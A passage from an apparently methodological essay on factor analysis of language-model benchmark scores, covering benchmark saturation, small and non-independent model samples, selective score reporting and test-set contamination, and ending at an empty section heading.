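The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports the score of 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores for November in two posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

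In March, nearly every model scored at the floor, so this benchmark would have added almost nothing to a factor analysis. Once a few models could play, its correlations with other tests would have depended mostly on those models' lead. The benchmark still separates the best models on the standard setup, but at least one of them has reached the ceiling on the adapted setup.

The setup changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. If a researcher took some models' scores from one setup and some from the other, this gap would appear in the factor analysis as a difference in ability. If several benchmarks mixed setups in the same way, the gap could form a factor.

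Replacing saturated benchmarks also leaves gaps in the score matrix. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the cells are empty. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that didn't exist yet, and developers no longer report some of the old benchmarks for new models. Adding MMLU-Pro to a battery of five benchmarks cut the number of models with complete scores from 19 to nine, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%. The new test and the loss of ten models could both have contributed.

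### The rise and fall of the general factor

The models in Krakauer's study were released between February 2019 and December 2025. The main analysis divides them into four periods and applies principal component analysis to each period's scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval). The last column of this table corrects an error in the published second eigenvalues.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component share | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
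|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer attributes the peak of 92% to the fact that developers were all training larger models on more data at the time, which improved every ability together. The later fall would then reflect specialization, as developers turned to long chains of reasoning, software tools and extra training on code. In this account, models still have a strong general factor, but more specialized abilities are developing beneath it.

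The error is visible in the last period. The eigenvalues of four tests must add up to 4, but a share of 64% means a first eigenvalue of 2.56, and adding the published second eigenvalue of 1.88 gives 4.44. The likely cause is mixing two definitions of variance, one that divides by the number of models, n, and one that divides by n − 1. This would make each published second eigenvalue too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), so multiplying by (n − 1)/n would correct it. For the two middle periods, the corrected values match those in Krakauer's appendix.

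The first period provides another check because its three models can produce at most two components. The second component must therefore account for the 21% of the variance that the first does not explain, or 0.84 out of 4. This agrees with the corrected eigenvalue of 0.83 apart from rounding. Krakauer reports that the second eigenvalue exceeds 1, the threshold of the Kaiser criterion, in both the first and last periods, but after the correction it exceeds 1 only in the last.

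That period has only four models, and Krakauer treats its second factor as suggestive only. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. The factor's proposed meaning is also uncertain. Krakauer describes it as separating deep search, measured by MATH and GPQA, from broad recall, measured by the other three tests. But GPQA was not one of the four tests analyzed, so MATH alone represents deep search.

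### Removing the time trend

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which could create a general factor even if the abilities had nothing else in common. To test this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, and the other benchmarks fell in between.

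If release date accounts for a share d of the variance in two tests that correlate at r, the correlation that remains is

r′ = (r − d) / (1 − d).

A first component share of 90% across five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.875. If d is 0.60, near the middle of the reported range, the formula gives 0.69. Krakauer found an average of 0.71 and a first component share of 77%. So a model that does unusually well for its release date on one test tends to do so on the others. This is better evidence for a general factor than the original 90%, although a straight line can't remove all the effects of time if progress speeds up or levels off.

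Krakauer also notes that the same five tests give a share of 77% in the third period, and takes the match with the detrended figure as confirmation that both methods measure the general factor without the time trend. But the match could be a coincidence. The 19 models in the detrended analysis include seven from the second period, when the share was 92%. If both periods' figures were free of the time trend, a pooled figure would more likely fall between 77% and 92%. The 92% may include some of the trend, though, because the second period lasted 13 months and MATH scores rose by 34 points a year.

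### Could lost spread explain the fall?

Across all 22 models with complete scores on the four tests, Krakauer finds a first component share of 93%. As models are added one by one in order of release, the share peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. Krakauer argues that the early models hide the split because they are so much weaker than the later ones that the general factor dominates the pooled data. But by the same reasoning, the share could be low in the last period because those weak models are absent.

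The pooled share of 93% implies an average correlation of 0.91. According to the range restriction formula, this correlation would fall to 0.43, the average in the last period, if the models' spread on the general factor shrank to 27% of its pooled size and nothing else changed.

A reduction of that size is plausible. Krakauer placed the 19 models that had scores on all five tests on a scale from 0 (weakest) to 100 (strongest). GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 14 and GPT-4 scores 58, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, two of the four models in the last period, both score 100. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval were probably close to their ceilings by then. For example, the curve Krakauer fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%. MATH may have been the only one of the four tests with much room left for scores to rise, which would also explain why it stands apart from the other three.

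The fall between the second and third periods is based on seven models in each and is harder to dismiss. On five tests, the share dropped from 92% to 77%. But by the same formula, this drop would occur if the spread on the general factor shrank to just 55% of its earlier size. The second period included Llama 2 70B Chat, which scores 0 on the scale, and GPT-4, which scores 58, while the third began with models such as GPT-4o, which scores 86. For a single pair of tests, the difference between the implied correlations of 0.89 and 0.72 is less than one standard error.

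Krakauer also tested the series of pooled shares for a break and found one in early 2024 (p = 0.004, calculated by shuffling the series many times). Each value shares all but one of its models with the next, so neighbouring values are similar even if nothing changes. Shuffling removes that similarity, which makes the test too likely to mistake ordinary drift for a break, as Krakauer partly acknowledges.

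After the first component is removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests become negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer also takes this as evidence of specialization, reading it as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But removing the first component almost guarantees a negative average. When all tests have nearly equal weights, removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. For p tests, the average correlation is then −1/(p − 1), which is −0.25 for five.

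Individual correlations vary widely around that average. MATH and GPQA still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA correlate at −0.80. The same pairs are the most strongly correlated after the time trend is removed. Models may have separate abilities for reasoning and for carrying out routine steps, but MATH and GPQA are also harder than GSM8K, so the pattern could partly be a difficulty factor. Krakauer applied parallel analysis to seven of the analyses, and it did not keep a second component in any of them.

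A larger score matrix could separate the two explanations. A researcher could compare the first component's share in the newest models with its share in groups of older models whose scores are equally close together. If the older groups had equally low shares, lost spread would be enough to explain the fall. If their shares stayed high, specialization would be more likely. Testing the newest models on several harder benchmarks for each ability would also help, because their scores would spread out again.

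### Putting old and new benchmarks on one scale

One response to saturation is to put old and new benchmarks on the same scale by using models tested on both, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. A simple example uses the item response curve with no guessing (c = 0) and a steepness of α = 1. If an old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, model A, which scores 50% on it, has an ability of 0, and model B, which scores 88%, has an ability of 2. Model B scores 12% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its ability is 5. Models A and C are now on the same scale although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

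This makes it possible to compare models across years, but it can't show how many factors there are, because it assumes that both benchmarks measure the same single ability. If the new benchmark also required planning and the old one did not, model C's lead would reflect both general ability and planning, and the scale couldn't separate the two.

### Matching questions to ability

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) choose different questions for each model, as some computerized exams do for people. They first used the answers of 102 models to estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates models. A new model then gets one question at a time. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that is most informative at that level. If models can't get a question right by guessing,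 it is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

They tried the method on six benchmarks, using versions of six models saved at successive points during training. A benchmark that still works should give later versions higher scores. With 50 random questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and percent correct averaged 0.62. With 50 chosen questions, and estimated ability in place of percent correct, it averaged 0.86. On HellaSwag, one model's accuracy stayed flat for the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising.

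Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding bad questions. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection. When a model scores near the ceiling, such questions can account for a large share of its remaining errors, and those errors are weak evidence of its ability.

Researchers could run factor analyses on these ability estimates, one for each benchmark, instead of on percent-correct scores. That would restore some of the spread near the top, but only as far as the hardest questions allow. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question none of the original models could answer gets the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would quickly reach those questions, and the method could not tell which were harder until more models had answered them.

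### Stricter scoring

Researchers can also keep easy questions and require more consistent answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions, those five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, which widened the spread among them from two points to about 12.

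A wider range of scores doesn't always mean better measurement. If tries are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time will be right four times in a row 92% of the time, and a model that is right 96% of the time will do so 85% of the time. The gap grows from two points to seven, but random error in the original scores grows by about the same factor. Repeating the questions reduces that error, however the researcher scores the answers.

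Strict scoring adds new information when models with the same accuracy make different kinds of errors. Suppose two models average 97%. One always fails the same 3% of the questions, so it still passes 97% when it must answer each question correctly four times in a row. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, so it passes only about 89%. If several benchmarks in a battery used strict scoring, this difference could appear as a consistency factor that would not show up in ordinary scores.

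The remaining errors may also come from a narrower set of skills than the full benchmark covers. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. The restored spread among the best models may therefore mostly reflect differences in visual perception, and the benchmark could load on a visual factor even though many of its questions contain only text.

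## How many models are enough, and do near-copies count?

Factor analyses of language models have used from three or four models to more than 4,000. With few models, every correlation is imprecise, and one or two unusual models can shape a whole factor. A large sample can also contain much less information than its size suggests, because many public leaderboard entries are slight variations on the same base models.

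### Why there is no fixed minimum

Methodologists used to recommend at least 100, 200 or 250 test-takers for a factor analysis, or three to ten per test. MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues showed in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (1999) that no single minimum can be right. The factor equation assumes that the error terms of different tests are uncorrelated. Even if this is true in the population, they correlate slightly by chance in a sample, and these correlations can appear in the results as shared ability. With 60 test-takers, a typical chance correlation is about 0.13.

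The damage depends on each test's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain. If two tests have communalities of 0.8, the error terms make up a fifth of each test's variance, so a chance correlation of 0.13 between the error terms shifts the correlation between the tests by 0.2 × 0.13, or about 0.03. With communalities of 0.3, the shift is 0.09.

MacCallum and colleagues checked this with simulated data. They built populations with known factors, drew samples of 60 to 400 test-takers, and compared the factors in each sample with the true ones. Some analyses failed altogether, because the program never settled on an answer or gave a test a negative error variance. This table shows the percentage that succeeded:

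| Communalities | 20 tests, 3 factors, 60 test-takers | 10 tests, 3 factors, 60 test-takers | 20 tests, 7 factors, 60 test-takers | 20 tests, 7 factors, 400 test-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 97 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 99 | 17 | 81 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 87 | 75 | 4 | 81 |

When communalities were high or mixed, 60 test-takers were enough to recover three factors well, and 100 were enough for seven. When communalities were low, 200 were enough for three factors, but even 400 were too few for seven. More tests per factor also helped, mainly at low communalities. MacCallum and colleagues suggest at least 300 test-takers if communalities are low and each factor has only three or four tests, and well over 500 if there are also many factors.

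Language model scores usually have high communalities. Ilić and Gignac's general factor alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in their tests, so fewer than 100 independent models might be enough to estimate its loadings. Preacher and MacCallum describe similarly small samples with high communalities in behavior genetics. They reject general minimum sample sizes, and add that how well an analysis recovers the factors depends on how closely the factor equation matches the way the scores arise.

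The 1999 simulations can't show how many models a researcher needs to determine the number of factors, because the program was given that number. They also used normally distributed scores.

Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models, fewer than half the smallest sample in the simulations. Their results seem to meet the conditions for a small sample, because three factors explain 82% of the variance and there are nine tasks per factor on average. But the 82% comes from the same 29 models, and small samples inflate such figures. In random data of the same size, with unrelated tasks, three components would explain about 34% of the variance.

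### The n − 1 limit and loadings above 1

A sample of n models can produce at most n − 1 components. The analysis first subtracts each test's average score, so the deviations on each test add up to zero, and the last model's deviations can be calculated from the others. With two models, every pair of tests correlates at exactly 1 or −1, and a single component explains all the variance.

The eigenvalues must still add up to the number of tests. With four tests and four models, as in Krakauer's last period, the three nonzero eigenvalues add up to 4 and average 1.33. Even if the tests are unrelated, chance alone can easily push the second eigenvalue above 1.

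A loading above 1 can be another sign of trouble. If a test loads on only one factor, a loading of 1.07 would mean that the factor accounts for 114% of the test's variance. That would leave −14% for the error term, but a variance can't be negative. Psychologists call this a Heywood case.

Two loadings in Burnell and colleagues' main solution exceed 1, but they are not Heywood cases, because the factors correlate and the other loadings offset them. Together, the three factors explain about 91% of the variance in TruthfulQA and 98% in BBQ. In the Bayesian analysis, however, BBQ loads at 1.06 on its only factor. If that factor has a variance of 1, it would explain 112% of BBQ's variance, so the estimate must be imprecise.

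The simulations show that chance alone can produce a Heywood case in a small sample, but in a large sample the factor solution itself becomes a more likely cause. Ilić and Gignac found a loading of 1.07 for HellaSwag in their two-factor solution and took it as a sign of instability. In their original solution, which had four abilities under a general factor, two of the abilities had significantly negative leftover variances. If the 591 models were independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

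### Two models and a reasoning factor

Burnell and colleagues published each model's score on each factor. The scores average zero, so a model's share of a factor's variance is its squared score divided by the sum of all the squared scores. On reasoning, two versions of InstructGPT, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, score 3.58 and 3.11. Their squares total 22.49, out of 28.79 for all 29 models, so these two models account for 78% of the variance.

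| Factor | Most extreme models | Share of variance in factor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 | 78% |
| Language modelling | InstructGPT ada | 56% |
| Comprehension | Cohere small and GPT-3 ada | 35% |

In a sample of 29 from a normal distribution, the most extreme value typically accounts for about a fifth of the variance, and the two most extreme together account for about a third. Comprehension fits this pattern, but reasoning and language modelling do not.

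Two extreme models can create a high correlation between otherwise unrelated tests. The two davinci models average 3.35 on reasoning and the other 27 average −0.25, a gap of 8.7 times the standard deviation among the 27. If two tests were uncorrelated among the 27 models but the davinci models led by this margin on both, the correlation across all 29 would be about 0.84.

HELM's mathematics scores show a similar gap. The 2023 paper *StarCoder* used HELM's reasoning tasks to compare a code-writing model with the largest or most recent model from each eligible family. Wizwand's *natural language reasoning on helm* lists scores from the same month as the paper, in unlabeled columns, two of which appear to be GSM8K and MATH. The top two models on the list score 57% and 51% on GSM8K, and 41% and 39% on MATH. The next eight score 5% to 14% on GSM8K, and 0% to 15% on MATH.

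Across these ten models, GSM8K and MATH correlate at 0.95, close to the 0.96 in Burnell and colleagues' data. Without the top two models, the correlation falls to 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to 0.89. Burnell and colleagues used a different set of 29 models, but many of those are smaller or older models from the same families, so most of them probably scored near the floor on both tasks too.

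The davinci models were much better at these tasks, but a large gap between two models and the rest is little evidence of why. The two come from the same developer, are the same size and had similar training, so anything else they share could explain the gap as well as a general reasoning ability could.

A few models also affect the apparent link with instruction tuning. Correlations calculated from the published tables are −0.48 between tuning and language modelling and 0.48 between tuning and reasoning, whereas the paper reports −0.50 and 0.44. Removing the two smallest InstructGPT models, ada and babbage, weakens the correlation with language modelling to −0.29, with a confidence interval from about −0.60 to 0.10. Removing the two davinci models lowers the correlation with reasoning to 0.21. Burnell and colleagues suggest that ada and babbage may have been too small to tune without disrupting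 what they had already learned. Tuning may therefore lower language modelling scores mainly in very small models.

These calculations leave out some of the models but keep the published factor scores. A full check would repeat the factor analysis without those models, which is possible because the data and code are public.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and called for a larger one. They were reassured that their Bayesian analysis agreed with their other results, but it used the same high correlations that the two davinci models produced. Bayesian methods limit how far noisy data can shift the estimates, but they can't make up for the lack of models with intermediate reasoning scores.

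Leaving out models at random is a weaker check than leaving out the most influential ones. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of their 60 models five times. Each removal had about a 9% chance of including both members of a given pair, so there was about a 64% chance that none of the five would remove both members of a pair like the davinci models.

### From 3,862 entries to 591

Large leaderboards reduce the influence of any one model, but their entries are often closely related. A fine-tune is a copy of an existing model with some extra training, a merge combines the parameters of several models, and a quantization stores a model's parameters with less precision. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are such variants of a few base models. They call this problem pseudo-replication, and it makes estimates look too precise and skews the factors towards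 the model families with the most entries.

Ilić and Gignac started with the leaderboard's 3,862 entries and used a clustering program to group nearly identical models, which cut the list to 2,680. They then removed 264 models that were no longer on the site three months later and one duplicate whose name differed only in capitalization, which left 2,415.

From these, the researchers made two smaller samples. The first contained 1,599 models that they judged to be distinct based on name and size. The second contained the 591 models used in the main analysis. For this sample, they treated two models as too similar if both had the same number of parameters and one name could be turned into the other with 20 or fewer single-character edits.

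Names are a rough guide to how models are related. Any two names of 20 characters or fewer are within 20 edits of each other, so this rule can treat unrelated models as copies if they are the same size. It can also keep two fine-tunes of the same base model if their names are long and different.

The results were very similar in all three samples. This is good evidence that near-copies did not create the general factor, but it doesn't show that the remaining models are independent. If a leaderboard contained ten exact copies of every model, removing nine of each would leave every correlation unchanged and only make the correlations look less precise. All three samples could also over-represent the same popular base models, since the two smaller samples were drawn from the 2,415 models in the largest.

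### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give the same precision as the related ones. Suppose a leaderboard has n models in equal families of m, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family on the same test. For two tests that are unrelated to each other and have the same ρ, the precision of their correlation corresponds to

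effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²).

With 600 models in 30 families of 20, this gives:

| Similarity within families (ρ) | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 46 |
| 1 | 30 |

Near-copies also affect the number of factors. With 12 tests and 600 independent models, eigenvalues from random data reach about 1.3. With an effective sample of 46, they would reach roughly 2.3. Ordinary parallel analysis generates 600 independent random rows, so it would use the lower threshold and could keep a factor that reflects only the quirks of a few model families.

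Counting near-copies as independent models would also make confidence intervals too narrow. Ilić and Gignac report a correlation of 0.54 between model size and the general factor, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.59. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of single models from their data and treats each model as independent. If their 577 models with usable sizes were equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.71.

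Resampling by family avoids this problem. The researcher groups the models by base model, draws whole families at random with replacement until the sample has as many families as the original data, and repeats the factor analysis on all their members. Doing this many times shows how much the loadings and the number of factors depend on which families are included. The method works poorly with only a few families, but it can still show that a result is fragile.

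The models Burnell and colleagues studied come from eight developers. If we treat each developer as a family, about 34% of the resamples would contain no OpenAI models, and so neither of the davinci models. If a reasoning factor disappeared from those resamples, we would learn more about OpenAI's models than about language models in general.

In their analysis of how model size affects ability, Hardy and colleagues included a separate effect for each contributor, the person or organization that submitted a model, so that contributors with many entries would not make the results look too precise. Grouping models by contributor is different from grouping them by family, because one contributor can submit fine-tunes of several base models and many contributors can submit fine-tunes of the same one. Hardy and colleagues did not include the contributor effect in their comparison of six factor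 solutions.

### Missing and selectively reported scores

Missing scores can shrink a sample quickly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised coverage of its core tasks to 96.0%. If the remaining 4% of scores were missing at random, each model would have a 33% chance of complete results on 27 tasks, so a researcher who required complete results would keep about ten models. In practice, gaps tend to cluster in a few models and tasks, so dropping those first, as Burnell and colleagues did, keeps more data than dropping every incomplete model.

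If a battery mixes old and new benchmarks, keeping only models with complete results also tends to leave models from the middle of the period. These are likely to be more alike, and this range restriction weakens the general factor.

A researcher can instead calculate each correlation from all the models that have scores on both tests. But the correlations then come from different samples and may be inconsistent. For example, tests A and B could correlate at 0.9, B and C at 0.9, and A and C at 0. No complete set of scores could produce these three correlations, because their matrix has a negative eigenvalue (−0.27).

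Another option, full-information maximum likelihood, fits the factor solution to whatever scores each model has. This works well if whether a score is missing depends only on the scores that are reported, as when developers skip a hard benchmark after a model does badly on an easier one. The results can be biased if developers run the hard benchmark and withhold the score because it is low.

Selective reporting can make the general factor look stronger or weaker. Suppose all tests correlate at 0.70 because of one general factor, and developers withhold any score below what they would expect from the model's general ability. This removes the lower half of each test's specific variation, and the correlation between published scores rises to 0.87. If developers instead publish both scores on a pair of tests only for models whose total is above average, the spread in general ability shrinks and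 the correlation falls to 0.35.

Leaderboards that run the tests themselves prevent developers from hiding single scores, but contributors still choose which models to submit and can withdraw them later. About 10% of the models left after clustering (264) disappeared before Ilić and Gignac's analysis. The general factor would look weaker if contributors mostly withdrew weak models, because the remaining ones would be more alike, and stronger if they mostly withdrew models with uneven scores.

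## What does contamination do to the factors?

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Contamination affects the factors when some models gain more points than others. If every model gained the same number of points on a test, the correlations would not change, because each model's distance from the average would stay the same. Uneven gains can weaken or strengthen correlations, depending on which tests leak and which models benefit.

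### Adding a leak to the factor equation

Suppose each score is the sum of three parts:

x = ag + bk + e.

Here g is ability, k is leaked knowledge of the test's questions and e is error. Both g and k have a variance of 1. If leaked knowledge is unrelated to ability, the covariance between two tests is

a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the leaked knowledge of the two tests. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the scores. With a = 0.7, an error variance of 0.51 and no leak, every test has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.49.

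Now suppose one test leaks, with b = 0.4. Its variance rises by 0.4² to 1.16, while its covariance with the other tests stays at 0.49. The correlation falls to 0.49/√1.16, or about 0.45, just as it would if the leak were extra noise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that exposure makes single questions worse at separating models.

If three tests leak to the same models, the covariance among them rises to 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. If the leak replaces some of the error, the variance stays at 1 and the correlation is also 0.65. If the leak adds to the variance, the correlation is 0.65/1.16, or 0.56. Either way, the three tests correlate more strongly with one another than with clean tests, which creates a group factor. A researcher would probably name it after a subject, although the tests may share only a source of training data. In a battery of three leaked and three clean tests,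 the second eigenvalue is only about 0.7, so the Kaiser criterion would exclude this factor. A rule based on fit could retain it in a large sample.

When the leak affects every test, all the correlations rise to 0.65 or 0.56, so no group of tests stands out and the result looks like a stronger general factor. With 12 tests, the first component's share of the variance rises from 53% to 68% or 60%, respectively. It is impossible to tell from the correlations alone that the leak caused the increase.

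A leak concentrated in the strongest models also adds to the general factor, even if only one test leaks. Suppose leaked knowledge has a correlation of 0.5 with ability. The leaked test's covariance with ability then rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.9, and its correlation with a clean test rises from 0.49 to 0.53. If the leak mostly helps weak models instead, with a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two tests falls from 0.49 to 0.37.

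Kearns argues that using many benchmarks can cancel out problems such as contamination, by the law of large numbers. Averaging many tests does shrink the effect of separate leaks, along with the error, but it doesn't shrink the effect of a leak the tests share. In an average of many tests like those above, a shared leak would account for 0.16/(0.49 + 0.16), or about 25%, of the variance.

### Leaked test sets in four models

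Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaks in four base models, which had not yet gone through instruction tuning. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer, although none of this was in the input. These are some of the results for 20 benchmarks:

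| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
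| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

MiMo's leak is mostly in coding, while ERNIE's covers coding, mathematics and science. If a score matrix contained several models like ERNIE, these four benchmarks could form a group factor even though they don't share a subject.

Marking leaked questions wrong overcorrects for contamination. It moves ERNIE from first place to last and cuts its HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, although ERNIE could probably solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them. A factor analysis of the adjusted scores could produce the same group factor with its sign reversed, because the contaminated models would now score too low on the same tests. Removing the leaked questions for every model would be fairer, but it would leave only about six of HumanEval's 164 problems. Dropping the benchmark or the model would be better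 than either adjustment.

A score can still be contaminated when the leak rate is zero, because the method misses models that have memorized an answer but do not reproduce the question word for word.

### Practice without leaked questions

A model can also gain an advantage from training on a test's format or subject without seeing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

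They changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, to separate the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. These benchmarks normally use a cloze format, which scores the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists the options and asks the model to pick one.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
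|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The multiple-choice and cloze formats used the same questions, so memorized questions are unlikely to explain why the newer models led only in multiple choice. On MMLU, their lead also shrank, from about 7 points in multiple choice to less than 1 in the cloze format.

Nine of the 12 tests behind Ilić and Gignac's general factor consisted of MMLU questions, so if some models had practised multiple-choice questions more than others, the correlations among all nine would rise. In the leak equation, practice has the same effect as leaked knowledge shared by several tests, even if no test question has leaked.

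Developers can fit a model to a benchmark without meaning to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, notes that this can happen when they keep choosing methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions before testing it. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 means an identical order), rose from 0.52 to 0.76.

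The second component's share of the variance fell from 13% to 7%. If the team standardized the scores, these shares correspond to eigenvalues of about 3.1 and 1.7. Random data with 24 tests and 61 models produce eigenvalues of up to about 2.7, so parallel analysis would probably find two factors before the extra training and one after it. The Kaiser criterion would keep the second component both times, because it keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1.

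Unequal practice may therefore have produced much of the second component, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But fine-tuning can also strengthen correlations by raising weak models' scores above the floor, and it can erase real differences, such as a lead in mathematics gained from training on more mathematics. It also does not undo a model's memorization of leaked test questions.

The same study measured how well models predict text published in 2025, after every model in the sample had been released. Before fine-tuning, model rankings on text prediction agreed only moderately with rankings on the 24 benchmarks (tau = 0.48). After fine-tuning, agreement rose to 0.74, almost the same as between the benchmarks themselves. Burnell and colleagues' separate language modelling factor may therefore partly reflect how much each model had been trained to answer questions.

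### Which models do worse on fresh questions?

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares 47 public models' answers to original and reworded questions from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. A model that has memorized a question should do worse when the wording changes. Xiao and Cheng first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. For models trained on the test questions, the original score minus the reworded score was 18.7 points higher than for a clean model. For models trained only on the legitimate training questions, it was 1.2 points lower than for a clean model.

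Among the public models, rankings on the original and reworded questions correlated at 0.997. With newly written questions in place of reworded ones, the correlation was 0.972. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed signs of contamination on both comparisons:

| Model | Benchmark | Advantage over reworded questions | Advantage over new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | GSM8K | 16.4 points | 6.1 points |
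| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | MMLU | 3.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Yi-34B | MMLU | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |

(These advantages are relative to the median public model.)

Within single benchmarks, model rankings on the original and reworded questions correlated at 0.976 or higher. If 0.976 is treated as an ordinary correlation, differences between the two versions, including noise, account for only about 5% of the variance. A leak of 0.4 in the equation above would account for 14%. Leaked wording therefore probably had little effect on the factors for models like these. But the comparison can't detect a leak that also helps with reworded questions. The 47 models are also older than the four that Qin and colleagues tested, and far fewer than the thousands of fine-tunes on public leaderboards.

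Models can gain different amounts from the same contamination. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately contaminated several models. In the intensive condition, one model gained 54.7 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on MMLU, while another gained 18.7 on GSM8K and 18.8 on MMLU. Some of this variation may reflect how much room each model had to improve. Still, a benchmark that leaked to every model could change the correlations between benchmark scores.

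Coding agents score much lower on modified tasks. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and on MaxxBench versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Drops this similar would barely change the correlations, and they may reflect harder tasks rather than contamination. There is more direct evidence of a leak for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. On nine of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, its output included rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor.

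Replacing a contaminated benchmark with a different one is a weaker check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends switching from that benchmark to SWE-bench Pro because of contamination. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A model's lower score on SWE-bench Pro can therefore reflect broken tasks there as well as leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified.

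In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) built a better control into their benchmark of 820 problems. They kept every problem private until they had tested the first models, then released 615 and held back 205. The first results show how scores on the two sets compare when no model has seen either. If later models improve more on the public set than on the private one, contamination becomes a more likely explanation.

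### Detecting leaks from right and wrong answers

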